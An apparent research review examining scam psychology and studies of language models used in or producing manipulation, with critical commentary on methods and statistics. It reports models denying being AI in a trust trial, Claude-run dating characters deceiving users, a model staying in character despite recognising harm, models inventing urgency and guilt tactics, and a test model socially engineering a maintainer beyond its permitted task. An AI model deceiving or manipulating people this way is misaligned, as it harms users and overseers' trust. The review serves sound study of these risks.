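The Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms* reports a call for researchers to study scams in real time. However, ethical limits make the most frightening scams the least likely to be tested directly. A review board might allow a mock warning about an account, but is very unlikely to let researchers convince someone that the police are coming to arrest them.

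### Why the game and the letters gave different answers

The simplest explanation is that the "hot" letters did not arouse anyone. Colour and emotional words do not necessarily arouse a reader, and the measures that Wood and Klapatch and colleagues describe do not include a rating of how readers felt. Kircanski and colleagues did check, and found that nearly half the people in the groups they tried to arouse did not respond as intended, even with money at stake, sound effects and 18 turns in every round. Participants in *Call to Claim your Prize*, who were paid 50 cents to read a letter on a screen, were probably even calmer.

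The letter experiments could also have missed a modest effect. Suppose a hot letter raised intention by half a point on the seven-point scale, as the game did among responders. In the earlier fee experiment, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.1. With 293 people split into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference would be

2.1 × √(1/146 + 1/147) ≈ 0.25.

The hot-and-cold experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a half-point effect, because an effect of that size would be about twice its standard error. Kircanski and colleagues had fewer people but took up to eight ratings from each, which evens out some of the differences between products. The letter studies can provide evidence against a large effect of hot wording, but not against a small one.

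Feeling might instead work through perceived benefit. An excited reader may think more about what the prize would buy, rate the offer as more beneficial and so be more willing to reply. The feeling would then add little to a statistical model that already includes perceived benefit, even though it had started the process. Something similar happened in *Call to Claim your Prize*, where a fee made people less willing to call but was no longer a significant predictor once the researchers added perceived risk and benefit to the model. The fee had presumably worked by making the offer look riskier or less worthwhile.

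This is a good reason not to treat the link between perceived benefit and compliance as evidence against arousal. But the letter studies do not show that arousal raises compliance by increasing perceived benefit. In Klapatch and colleagues' experiment, perceived benefit did not differ significantly between the emotional letter and the others. Participants may also have rated the benefit higher partly because they had decided to reply.

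Arousal may also matter less than the theories suggest, at least at the start of a scam. Nearly half the readers of a fairly dull letter were willing to make a phone call, a first step that seems to need only a possible gain and a low apparent cost. Arousal could matter more later, when the scammer asks for money and the target has reasons to refuse. The letter experiments hardly test that stage, and the rigged-game experiment leaves it out because participants were told to ignore the cost.

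On this evidence, arousal can probably make people somewhat keener on what they are offered, but none of these experiments shows that it makes them send money to a scammer. Kircanski and colleagues did not measure what people attended to, and they say the mechanism is unclear. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* therefore goes too far when it cites them for the claim that arousing tactics make people process a message superficially.

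### Whether waiting helps

If strong feelings soon fade, a delay should protect people. Kircanski and colleagues advise shoppers to decide before a high-pressure sale to wait until the next day to answer. In Britain, the national Stop! Think Fraud campaign tells people to pause and check whenever someone approaches them.

The advice is sensible, but the experiment did not test it, because players had 15 seconds to answer each question and none was asked to wait. Kircanski and colleagues support the advice by noting that the effect was weaker when they included non-responders. But those people had not shown the intended feeling, which is different from becoming aroused and then calming down.

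The second half of the game comes slightly closer to testing whether waiting helps. Average pleasant arousal across the whole excitement group rose by 0.69 points in the first four rounds, then fell to slightly below its starting level in the last four. If excitement was making people keener to buy, that effect should have faded too, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two halves among responders. This is only weak evidence against a benefit from waiting, because responders remained more excited than at the start in every round and the study was small for detecting such a change.

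A proper trial would arouse people, make some of them wait and ask all of them for a decision. It would also need to record what people did while they waited. If they calmed down, the trial would test Loewenstein's theory, but if they rang the bank, it would test the value of checking, which could help even someone who was calm all along.

Most of the prevention experiments that *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* describes test warnings, not delay. In one, by Scheibe and colleagues (2014), volunteers phoned vulnerable consumers to warn them about a scam. Two or four weeks later, a former telemarketer called with a mock offer of a government grant and asked for personal information. Warnings about either the same scam or a different one made people less likely to engage after two weeks, but only warnings about a different scam still had an effect after four. By contrast, a warning sent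 to 11,447 Danish bank customers made no difference to how many later became victims.

Timing may explain some of this. Wen and colleagues (2022) found that warnings worked best when they appeared on screen just before a suspicious payment and referred to that payment. Such a warning both informs and interrupts people when they may be frightened or excited, and the finding does not show how much of the benefit came from each.

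Kircanski and colleagues point out that scammers ignore laws giving buyers a cooling-off period, so these laws mainly protect people from misleading offers by legitimate companies. A bank or the police, however, can impose a delay without the scammer's cooperation. In Singapore, for example, the police can temporarily stop transactions on a victim's account while they investigate. Such holds are more promising than slogans because they don't require targets to notice that they are agitated or remember any advice.

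A hold stops the payment but not the scammer's calls, which in a "digital arrest" can go on for days. It also does little to change the mind of someone who calmly believes they are sending money to a fiancé.

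## A language model in the scammer's role: interviews and a seven-day trial

The laboratory experiments on arousal lasted minutes, too short a time to win anyone's affection. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports a week-long trial in which volunteers chatted every day with two strangers, one of whom was really a language model. On the last day, each stranger asked them to install an app. The researchers modelled the conversations on the step-by-step written playbooks that scam workers follow. They also interviewed five victims of romance-baiting scams and 145 insiders from the Southeast Asian operations that run them.

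### How a scam operation divides the work

Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of whom had been victims of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them between 2022 and 2025 through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and took notes instead of recordings for safety. The insiders know things that victims never see. However, survivors who reach a charity may differ from workers who stayed, and they have some reason to say they only copied out a script.

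Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into a hook, a line and a sinker. In the hook, workers send many opening messages and ask whoever replies about their job, family, daily routine and investing experience. They drop people who have little money, rarely answer or keep raising doubts. In the line, they spend weeks or months building affection and trust. In the sinker, scammers move the target onto a fake trading platform and take the money.

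The screening helps to explain why victims' accounts move so smoothly from one stage to the next. Workers look for lonely, responsive people who are not very sceptical, and by the time the line stage begins they have already dropped many of those likely to resist. The same tactics might be much less effective on a person chosen at random.

Most of the tactics that workers learned for the line stage were calm, and urgency came later, in the sinker. A survivor from a compound in Myawaddy, Myanmar, described lessons in giving targets "emotional value" and in using a personality test. Another survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, a job that most men wouldn't ask much about. Workers also learned from the playbook to express care as mild orders about meals and bedtimes, so that the target got used to obeying.

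Scammers could respond gently even when a victim resisted. One victim had long refused to invest because it seemed risky. The scammer praised this caution, apologised for causing any discomfort, and suggested that the victim help manage his account instead. Then he began to talk about moving to the same city and building a life together.

In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff worked on the hook and the line. Gressel and colleagues conclude that 87 percent of scam labour could readily be automated. The figure isn't enough to support that conclusion, because it comes from a single division and counts the people who hold these conversations, not the share of their work that a model could do well.

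Senior staff handled the final stage, the "sinker", themselves. The paper attributes this to all 145 insiders in one place, but its appendix counts 127 who described organised hand-offs. Either way, it was the normal arrangement. The insiders explained that this stage is short, needs improvisation and a careful reading of the target's emotions, and can waste weeks of work if it goes wrong. American boiler rooms similarly divided the work between openers and closers.

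### What the workers used ChatGPT for

In late 2024 the researchers began asking about AI in more detail. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Thirty of them reached it through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Their managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

The workers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, polish rough drafts, and write replies based on the conversation so far. One who spoke no English preferred it to Google Translate because "you can ask it to use different emotional tones". Fewer than 35 percent of the 34 workers described anything closer to automation, such as generating many variations of an opening message or using a model to keep several conversations going at once.

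Nobody described a model that ran the whole line, let alone a whole scam. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. All 34 had used ChatGPT, which suggests that by 2025 the practice was ordinary in the places they came from. They were not a random sample of scam workers, so the finding doesn't show that every compound used it.

### A week with two strangers

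The volunteers came from a university community and its wider networks. Thirty-two began the main trial and 22 finished it. They believed the study was about how people form relationships online, and agreed to text each of two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was a person and the other was a language model, mostly Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplemented by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model played a human character and denied being an AI when asked.

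Each partner presented as the opposite sex to the participant, but the conversations stayed platonic, so the trial tested friendship more than romance. The topics grew more personal as the week went on. The model's character talked about grief and, on the fourth day, pretended to be ill, which drew participants' sympathy. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. Participants then rated both partners before learning that one was a machine.

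Participants trusted the model more (*p* = .007 for the overall score). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner (*p* = .004). They also felt more connected to the model (*p* = .020). The model scored higher on reliability, such as keeping a promise (*p* = .076), and on a scale of trust in online contacts (*p* = .085), but these differences were not statistically significant. A strict correction for five comparisons would lower the usual threshold from .05 to .01. Only the overall score and emotional trust would still be significant, and they are not independent because the overall score includes emotional trust. The evidence on reliability is weaker, and a scammer who wants someone's savings presumably needs to seem reliable as well as kind.

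The model also got more people to install its app, 46 percent against 18 percent, or ten people against four in a group of 22. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no test of it. Because every participant dealt with both partners, the appropriate test looks only at people who installed one app and not the other. If all four who installed the human partner's app also installed the model's, then six people installed only the model's app and nobody installed only the human's, which gives *p* ≈ .03. If nobody installed both, the split is ten to four and *p* ≈ .18. The paper does not give the overlap, so chance remains a possible explanation.

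The ten people who withdrew said they lacked time or interest. If none of them would have installed either app, the rates among all 32 would fall to about 31 and 13 percent, with the model still ahead. But some may have lost interest because they found the model tiresome, and the ratings don't include them.

### What else differed between the partners

The human partner suggested a puzzle game, while the model's character suggested a productivity app that it claimed to have helped improve, and asked the participant to review it. Many people who would ignore a tip about a game would do a small favour for a friend who had worked on an app, particularly one who had been ill that week. This could account for a good part of the gap even if participants trusted both partners equally. The researchers could have controlled for this by having each partner recommend each app to half of the participants.

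The human partners were also beginners. They were recruited from a university, had six hours of training over two days, and chatted as part of their ordinary work duties. Real scam workers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss a quota. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers would probably have done better. The model outperformed novices, but it might not outperform an experienced worker in a compound.

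Participants sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the model, roughly two to four times as many as they sent to the person. They may have found the model better company, but it was also nearly always available, and a colleague who fits the chats around other work will seem less interested, however kind the messages are. The reason for the gap hardly matters to a criminal, who would benefit from a model's constant availability anyway, but it matters for judging whether the model was particularly skilled at winning trust.

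Compliance with both partners was probably also higher because each introduced itself as a member of the study team, which implied that the university vouched for it. Some participants may even have thought the app was part of the study. Participants had also agreed to keep talking for a week, whereas the target of a real scam can ignore the first message. The 46 percent is therefore a poor guide to how many people would install something for a stranger who texted them unexpectedly, and an even poorer guide to how many would send money.

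### Warmth without urgency

The model won people over with attentive warmth and a few appeals for sympathy. It made no threats, offered no prize and set no deadline. One participant felt "heard and understood", and another called its company "almost addictive", which is close to how one of Whitty's interviewees described her scammer's daily messages. The trial gives some support to the idea that affection leads people to comply, but this support is indirect because the trial didn't include a less warm version of the model making the same request. It offers no evidence about urgency or fear.

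Gressel and colleagues also did not measure arousal. They asked whether the chats left people feeling more positive, which concerns valence, and whether the messages had an emotional impact, which could mean many things. Much of the week's conversation was about food, work and hobbies, and it sounds calm. If it was, the model gained compliance by changing what people believed about their chat partner, as scammers seem to do in the quiet months of a romance scam.

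That explanation is still a guess. Participants did not say whether they complied because they thought the app was safe or because they didn't want to disappoint a friend. The paper also doesn't report whether the people who trusted the model most were the ones who installed its app. Trust and compliance were both higher on average for the model, but possibly for separate reasons.

Some participants did have doubts. One became suspicious because the answers were so "nice and caring", and asked the partner whether he was using AI. He replied that he was typing between work projects, and the participant believed him. When the model forgot someone's name, a casual apology was enough to satisfy them. These people noticed a warning sign and then accepted an explanation from the partner they doubted, like the women in Whitty's interviews who accepted a boarding pass as proof.

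Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, which is probably part of the explanation. But guessing would have given about 11 correct answers, so the model must have left recognisable clues. It is much easier to choose between two partners when you know one is a machine than to work out whether a single new friend is one.

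The model was following instructions throughout, so its success shows that it can win someone's trust when told to, but not whether a model would try to do so unasked. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial, either with experienced human partners or with the much stronger models released since.

### Language models in working scams

Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI already helps fraudsters personalise their stories. It forecasts that agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps on its own, will raise the threat to "unprecedented levels". The UN Office on Drugs and Crime also expects criminals to adopt such systems, according to NDTV's *Cybercrime Gangs Extorted Over $88 Billion In Scams From Asia-Pacific*.

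INTERPOL (2026) warns that agentic systems can already plan and run entire fraud campaigns, and that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional fraud. It does not explain in its announcement where the 4.5 figure comes from. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not show that AI causes the extra profit, because the richest and best-organised gangs may be the first to adopt AI.

The AI companies' own investigations give more detail about what scammers do with models, though each company sees only its own customers, and only those it catches. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that criminals fit AI into their existing routines rather than designing new ones around it, which matches what Gressel and colleagues' insiders described. OpenAI's investigators call the stages of a scam the "ping" (making first contact), the "zing" (stirring up emotion) and the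 "sting" (taking the money). They assume that strong emotion makes people easier to manipulate. The zing is broader than the line because it includes fear of a legal threat and excitement about a deal as well as attraction, and it can come in the first message.

One case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows scammers automating the early part of a scam. A network that very likely operated from Cambodia ran a fake dating agency aimed at young Indonesian men. Advertisements led them to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. On Telegram, human workers and automated messages continued the flirtation, and then a human "mentor" took over and pressed the target for larger and larger payments. The division of labour resembles the one in the compounds, except that the mentor also used ChatGPT to write the manipulative messages.

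The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. Its investigators thought that targeted advertising had done much to bring people in, so a scam's success may not be due to its AI-written text.

Urgency was missing from the trial but does appear in real cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for romance, investment and police-impersonation scams. The scammers promised risk-free returns, told targets to keep the conversations secret, and urged them to act before fictional bonuses expired. Because they used the model for both writing and translation, it is hard to tell how often they had decided to use urgency before turning to the model. The case also includes no comparison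 with messages that people wrote unaided, so it does not show whether the model made the pressure more effective.

In the largest known case, which went well beyond what the insiders had seen, a China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps and filled them mostly with characters run by Claude, while advertising the service as fully human. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports over 4,700 of these characters, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. They sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. The studio also hired roughly one real person for every three AI characters to make video calls and follow users on social media, so that the apps looked genuine.

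This studio had automated something very like the line, but it did not need a sinker because users paid for the conversation itself, buying coins when their allowance of messages ran out. Affection brought in money a little at a time, without an invented crisis or an investment opportunity about to close, and users spent more the longer they stayed fond of a character.

In Gressel and colleagues' tests, moderation filters missed romance-baiting dialogues because each message looks like ordinary friendliness on its own. Anthropic had the same problem with the dating apps, where no single exchange showed the deception or the charges. In a few of the conversations it sampled, including some in which a user had mentioned serious illness or acute distress, the model identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character.

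## Audits of model output: tactics that appear without being requested

The dating-app studio and the Cambodian networks set out to deceive people, so we can learn little from their cases about what a model does when nobody tells it to manipulate anyone. Several research teams have tested this by giving models more ordinary tasks, such as building a shop page or replying to a goodbye, and counting the tactics that appeared. The counts were high, but in some tasks the teams came close to asking for the tactics, and none had people do the same tasks for comparison.

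### Shop pages

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (2024), Krauß, McGill and colleagues recruited 20 people to build a web page for an imaginary shoe company with ChatGPT. Half made a product catalogue and half made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each participant then asked ChatGPT twice to revise the page so that more customers would buy the company's own shoe or sign up for the newsletter. Participants could state the goal but not how to achieve it, so the researchers discarded any session in which someone mentioned a button or a colour, told ChatGPT to highlight something, or used a word such as "force".

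The researchers searched the pages for deceptive designs, or "dark patterns", which steer users towards what the business wants at the users' expense. Fourteen of the 20 first drafts had none, and no first draft had a deadline or a low-stock warning. After two revisions, every page had at least one deceptive design, and the average was five.

The final pages contained 101 deceptive designs. Of these, 28 were limited-time messages (11), low-stock warnings (7), claims of high demand (6), countdown timers (2) or wording that shamed people for declining (2). Invented discounts (18) and visual tricks that made one option stand out (17) were more common, and both can steer people without agitating them much. ChatGPT often explained its choices by naming the intended effect, such as fear of missing out. It gave one mild warning, that a pre-ticked sign-up box might annoy people.

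Participants did not ask for urgency, but it appeared only after they asked for more sales. A useful comparison would have been two revisions with a different aim, such as making the page easier to read. The shop was also imaginary, so ChatGPT had no stock figures or sale dates to work from. "Only a few left" may have been filler for a developer to replace, and in one session ChatGPT suggested replacing its invented reviews with real ones. A developer who published the page unchanged would still mislead customers.

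Krauß and colleagues also tried the prompts from five sessions on two other models. Gemini 1.5 Flash produced zero to two deceptive designs per page and Claude 3.5 Sonnet two to six, compared with one to nine for ChatGPT. All these models are long out of date.

*Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger follow-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3. Each model wrote 15 kinds of shop component, such as a search panel or a form for cancelling a membership, and the researchers varied whose interests the instructions put first. Interaction designers checked all 1,080 components by hand.

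| Instructions | Components with a deceptive design |
|---|---|
| Usability principles | 46.7% |
| Nobody's interests mentioned | 52.5% |
| Business goals, such as maximising sales | 68.3% |

Business goals made a significant difference, and usability principles did not. The middle row is not a pure measure of what models do unasked, because every version of the instructions told the model to make the component closely resemble a real shopping site, and so to imitate an industry in which such tactics are common.

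Most of what Chen and colleagues counted also has little to do with arousal. About 63 percent of the 1,061 instances were visual steering or missing information, such as a sign-up form with no privacy policy. Only 149 instances were "social engineering", a category that includes urgency, scarcity and guilt, so at most 14 percent of components contained one. Forty-seven of the 149 played on a sense of loss, particularly in forms for cancelling a membership. One such form warned customers that they might never get their promotional price back if they left.

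When the researchers asked the models to explain their designs, the models often justified red buttons as a way to create urgency or excitement. The "hot" scam letters suggest that a bright colour may not arouse anyone. The explanations may also reflect how designers commonly talk about red rather than why the models chose it.

### What human designers do

Both papers cite Mathur and colleagues (2019), who examined about 11,000 shopping websites and estimated that at least 11.1 percent used deceptive designs. This figure is hard to compare with ChatGPT's 20 out of 20 because it is a minimum, and because ChatGPT had been told twice that the page wasn't selling enough. Nobody knows how many of the sites' designers had been told the same.

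The unit matters as well. Suppose 14 percent of components contain a social-engineering tactic and a website has 15 components, each with the same independent chance. The probability that the site contains at least one is

1 − 0.86¹⁵ ≈ 90%.

The same output could therefore produce a headline figure of 14 percent or 90 percent, depending on whether the researchers count components or sites.

Chen and colleagues found that social engineering made up 91 percent of the deceptive designs on the human-made sites and 14 percent of those the models wrote. When human designers deceive, they seem to rely on urgency, scarcity and social pressure much more than these models did. But these are shares of all deceptive designs, so they don't show whether a model's page is more or less likely than a person's to have a countdown timer. To find out, researchers could give professional designers the same three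 requests that ChatGPT received and have coders judge all the pages without knowing who made them.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

People who chat with an artificial friend or partner in a companion app often say goodbye before they leave, which is much like cancelling a membership. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two coders checked them for emotional manipulation.

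"Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" reports manipulative replies to 59 percent of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai and 13.5 percent on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. The average for the first five is 37.4 percent. The paper's abstract applies this figure to all 1,200 goodbyes, but the average across all six apps is 31 percent.

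The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, which appeared in about a third of the manipulative replies. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. The first tactic is the mildest, and whether it counts as manipulation is debatable, since a human friend might well say "You're leaving already?" Even if none of the replies in that category also used a stronger tactic, about 25 percent of all the replies from the five apps did.

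Nobody has coded human goodbyes in the same way, and it can be hard to tell manipulation from ordinary affection. In the interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that ended every turn with another question. One companion told a user who was leaving for school that it wanted to hear all about his day that night. Many parents say the same thing, though usually without a financial interest in the conversation.

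The audit measures products, and at least three parties can shape what a companion says: the company that trained the underlying model, the app's operator, and whoever wrote the character. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and Character.ai's users write their own characters. A character written as a jealous lover will naturally object when someone leaves. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let people leave. But it may differ from the others in its model, instructions and further training, so the comparison cannot identify which of these made the difference.

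### Whether the goodbye tactics work

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. The companion answered with one of six fixed replies, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these replies (the neutral one was slightly different) and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

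| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Would stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the neutral goodbye did. The paper's headline claim that manipulation increased engagement "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages, which was close to zero after the neutral goodbye. The most effective reply kept people about 80 seconds longer.

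The researchers call that reply a fear-of-missing-out appeal, but it seems to have worked through curiosity. In this group, every participant whose continued chat the researchers coded showed curiosity, often by asking what the companion wanted to say. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the other tactics, and many of those messages were complaints. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain the effect. Participants rated these feelings only after chatting, so people who had stayed may have inferred that they were curious.

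The neutral reply also ended the conversation, while the hint raised a question and left it unanswered. A harmless reply that ended in a question, such as whether the user wanted a reminder for tomorrow, might have kept people talking for a while too. Without that comparison, the experiment can't separate the effect of manipulation from that of ordinary politeness. The researchers coded 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75 percent of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and in 43 percent, the person replied politely.

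In a third experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. The tactic evidently works without the months of affection a romance scammer puts in, though it also gains far less.

The last column of the table is the most worrying. People disliked the clinging and the grabbing, but the hint made them no more likely to give up the app than a neutral goodbye did. A company that removed whatever its users complained about would probably stop using guilt but continue using the hint.

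### DarkBench and requests for friendship

An auditor can remove the operator's influence by testing a model without any product around it. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Mistral. Three of those models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, then each checked every reply for six dark patterns. On average, the patterns appeared in 48 percent of conversations.

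The category closest to a scammer's methods is "user retention", or trying to foster a sense of friendship with the user. It appeared in 77 percent of the relevant conversations, ranging from 41 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 percent for Llama 3 70B. But the prompts in this category were written to invite friendship. In one, the user has had a terrible day, has nobody to talk to and asks the model to be a friend. A kind stranger would probably reply warmly, and a judge applying the same test might well mark that reply as a dark pattern. A model that pretends to be human or to have missed the user goes further than the user asked, but the single yes-or-no label doesn't separate this from ordinary kindness.

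Kran and colleagues say they wrote the prompts to draw the patterns out, so the 77 percent figure doesn't measure how often a model tries to make itself indispensable in everyday chats. DarkBench also has no category for fear or urgency, but *CogManip* (2026), a later benchmark of longer conversations, has one for pressuring people through guilt, fear or a sense of responsibility.

### A goal, and a person who says no

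*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersuSafety, a test that more closely resembles a sales call. One model receives a goal and tries to persuade a second model, which plays the target and can refuse. The persuader can keep trying for up to 15 turns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scores the conversation for 15 unethical tactics, giving 0 if a tactic is absent, 1 if its use is unclear and 2 if it is clearly present. Human checkers found 92.6 percent of these judgements accurate.

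Of the 572 tasks, 472 had a harmful aim, such as a financial scam. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of these but used unethical tactics heavily in the ones it accepted. Liu and colleagues conclude that how readily a model refuses does not predict how it behaves once it has agreed. They may be right, but they scored each model only on the tasks it accepted, so Claude's score comes from a smaller and different set. These may have been tasks that looked harmless at first but were hard to accomplish honestly.

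The other 100 tasks are more relevant here because their aims were ethically neutral and did not call for manipulation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still averaged 1.29 for manipulative emotional appeals and 0.70 for guilt-tripping. When the researchers told the model about the target's weaknesses, such as a tendency to feel guilty, these scores rose to 1.77 and 1.28.

An average of 1.29 is not a rate, but it does set limits on one. If the judge was never unsure, clear emotional manipulation appeared in 1.29 / 2, or about 65 percent of conversations. If every other conversation was unclear, the share *s* of clear cases satisfies

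2*s* + (1 − *s*) = 1.29,

which gives 29 percent. The true figure lies somewhere between the two. By the same reasoning, it was between 77 and 89 percent once the model knew the target's weaknesses.

These rates are high for a neutral task, but there are reasons to discount them. A persuader given a note about someone's weaknesses may reasonably treat it as a hint to use them. The models were also playing characters with a background and a motive, and may have written what those characters would say. The score depends on where the judge draws the line between manipulation and the ordinary emotional appeals that charity fundraisers and parents often make. Liu and colleagues did not have people attempt the same tasks, so there is no human rate for comparison.

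Pressure on the persuader mattered less. Adding deadlines, penalties or competing demands to neutral tasks raised GPT-4o's average score across the tactics only from 0.24 to 0.29.

### Newer models

Stronger models have since replaced all the models in these audits. AI companies report their tests of new models in documents called system cards, which tend to concentrate on larger dangers. When it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. This overall measure covers deception and cooperation with misuse, among other things. A model could do well on it and still press hesitant customers with true but alarming statements. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", after incidents in cybersecurity tests.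 That estimate has little bearing on whether a model makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye.

Real conversations could better show what current models do unprovoked. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations with Claude to find how often AI undermines users' judgement about beliefs, values or actions. This problem is broader than emotional arousal, since a calm user can also hand over a decision to a confident adviser. On goodbyes, *CompanionSafe* (2026) includes a dialogue in which Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gives a user the receipt they asked for and lets them leave, but one dialogue can't show how often this happens.

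The clearest recent case of unrequested manipulation comes from a security test. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that went beyond its permitted task while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Without being told to manipulate anyone, it used social engineering to try to get the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Social engineering can involve calm deception, such as giving a false job title, so the incident is not evidence that the model used fear or urgency.

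### Which sense of "absorbed" the audits support

ChatGPT's comments on its own shop pages are good evidence that it recognizes the tactics, which is the weakest sense of learning them, because it could name a tactic and the feeling the tactic was meant to raise. The audits differ more on whether models use the tactics only on request or also choose them to pursue a goal.

| Audit | What the model had to do | Sense it supports |
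|---|---|---|
| Krauß and colleagues | Sell more, by any method | Unprompted use towards a goal |
| Chen and colleagues, business goals | Maximise sales and resemble a real shop | Unprompted use, mixed with requested imitation |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Unknown, because the apps' instructions are private | Ability to produce the tactic |
| Kran and colleagues, user retention | Answer someone who asks for a friend | Production on request |
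| Liu and colleagues, neutral tasks | Persuade, by any method | Unprompted use, at least in role-play |

The evidence that models use fear unprompted is weaker than the evidence for guilt and emotional appeals in conversation, or for deadlines on web pages. None of these audits found a model inventing a threat to frighten a real person.

Output alone also cannot show where a tactic came from. Krauß and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT learned its countdown timers from the many shopping sites in its training text. This is plausible, but post-training could also have favoured pages that raters found persuasive. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the companion apps' tactics came from optimisation of the model, the developers' prompts or a side effect of fine-tuning. Models trained in quite different ways can write the same sentence, so separating these causes requires changing the training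 and checking whether the tactic changes too.

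## Training experiments: learned from text or from reward?

Many experiments have tested how changes in training affect language models' behaviour, though almost none were designed to study scams. A model might invent a deadline or play on someone's guilt because it imitates text from pretraining, or because it learned in post-training that pressuring people is rewarded. The results bear on both explanations.

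### What each explanation predicts

If the text explanation is right, the tactics should already appear in a pretrained model that has never received a reward. They should become rarer if developers remove the text that contains them from the training data. They should also appear wherever the situation resembles that text, whether or not they work.

If models learn these tactics from reward, the tactics should become more common during post-training. The increase should be largest for the tactics that raise the reward score, and with the people they work on. It should also occur in a model trained on very little text about fraud.

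Both explanations could be partly true. Reward training works on answers the model produces, so it can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. In 10,000 training conversations, a tactic that the model uses in one conversation in 1,000 will appear about ten times, while a tactic it uses in one in ten million has only a 0.1 percent chance of appearing at all. The model might therefore pick up a range of tactics from pretraining text, and reward training might then determine which of them become habits.

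### Taking a topic out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training text could keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text. They trained one on all the text and the others on text with documents on the dangerous topics removed. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of all documents. On the harder of two tests of this knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance, yet they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They remained largely ignorant of the dangerous topics even after further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed.

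A similar filter for fraud might not prevent a model from manipulating people. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity (abusive or hateful language), which need no exact knowledge. A false deadline is much closer to a tendency. Writing that an offer ends at midnight takes no special instruction, and the idea appears in advertisements, novels and family arguments. Some parts of a scam are more like facts, such as the sequence of false officials in a "digital arrest". A filter might remove those without removing the model's ability to pressure people.

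Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information when a question came with a passage containing the answer; they did well on those questions. A criminal could paste a scam playbook into a conversation in the same way, so filtering would be a weak defence against people who ask for scam text.

### Changing the amount of bad text

Toxicity is a better comparison for manipulation than biology, because toxicity, like manipulation, is a way of treating people. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The posts made up 0 to 25 percent of the mixture.

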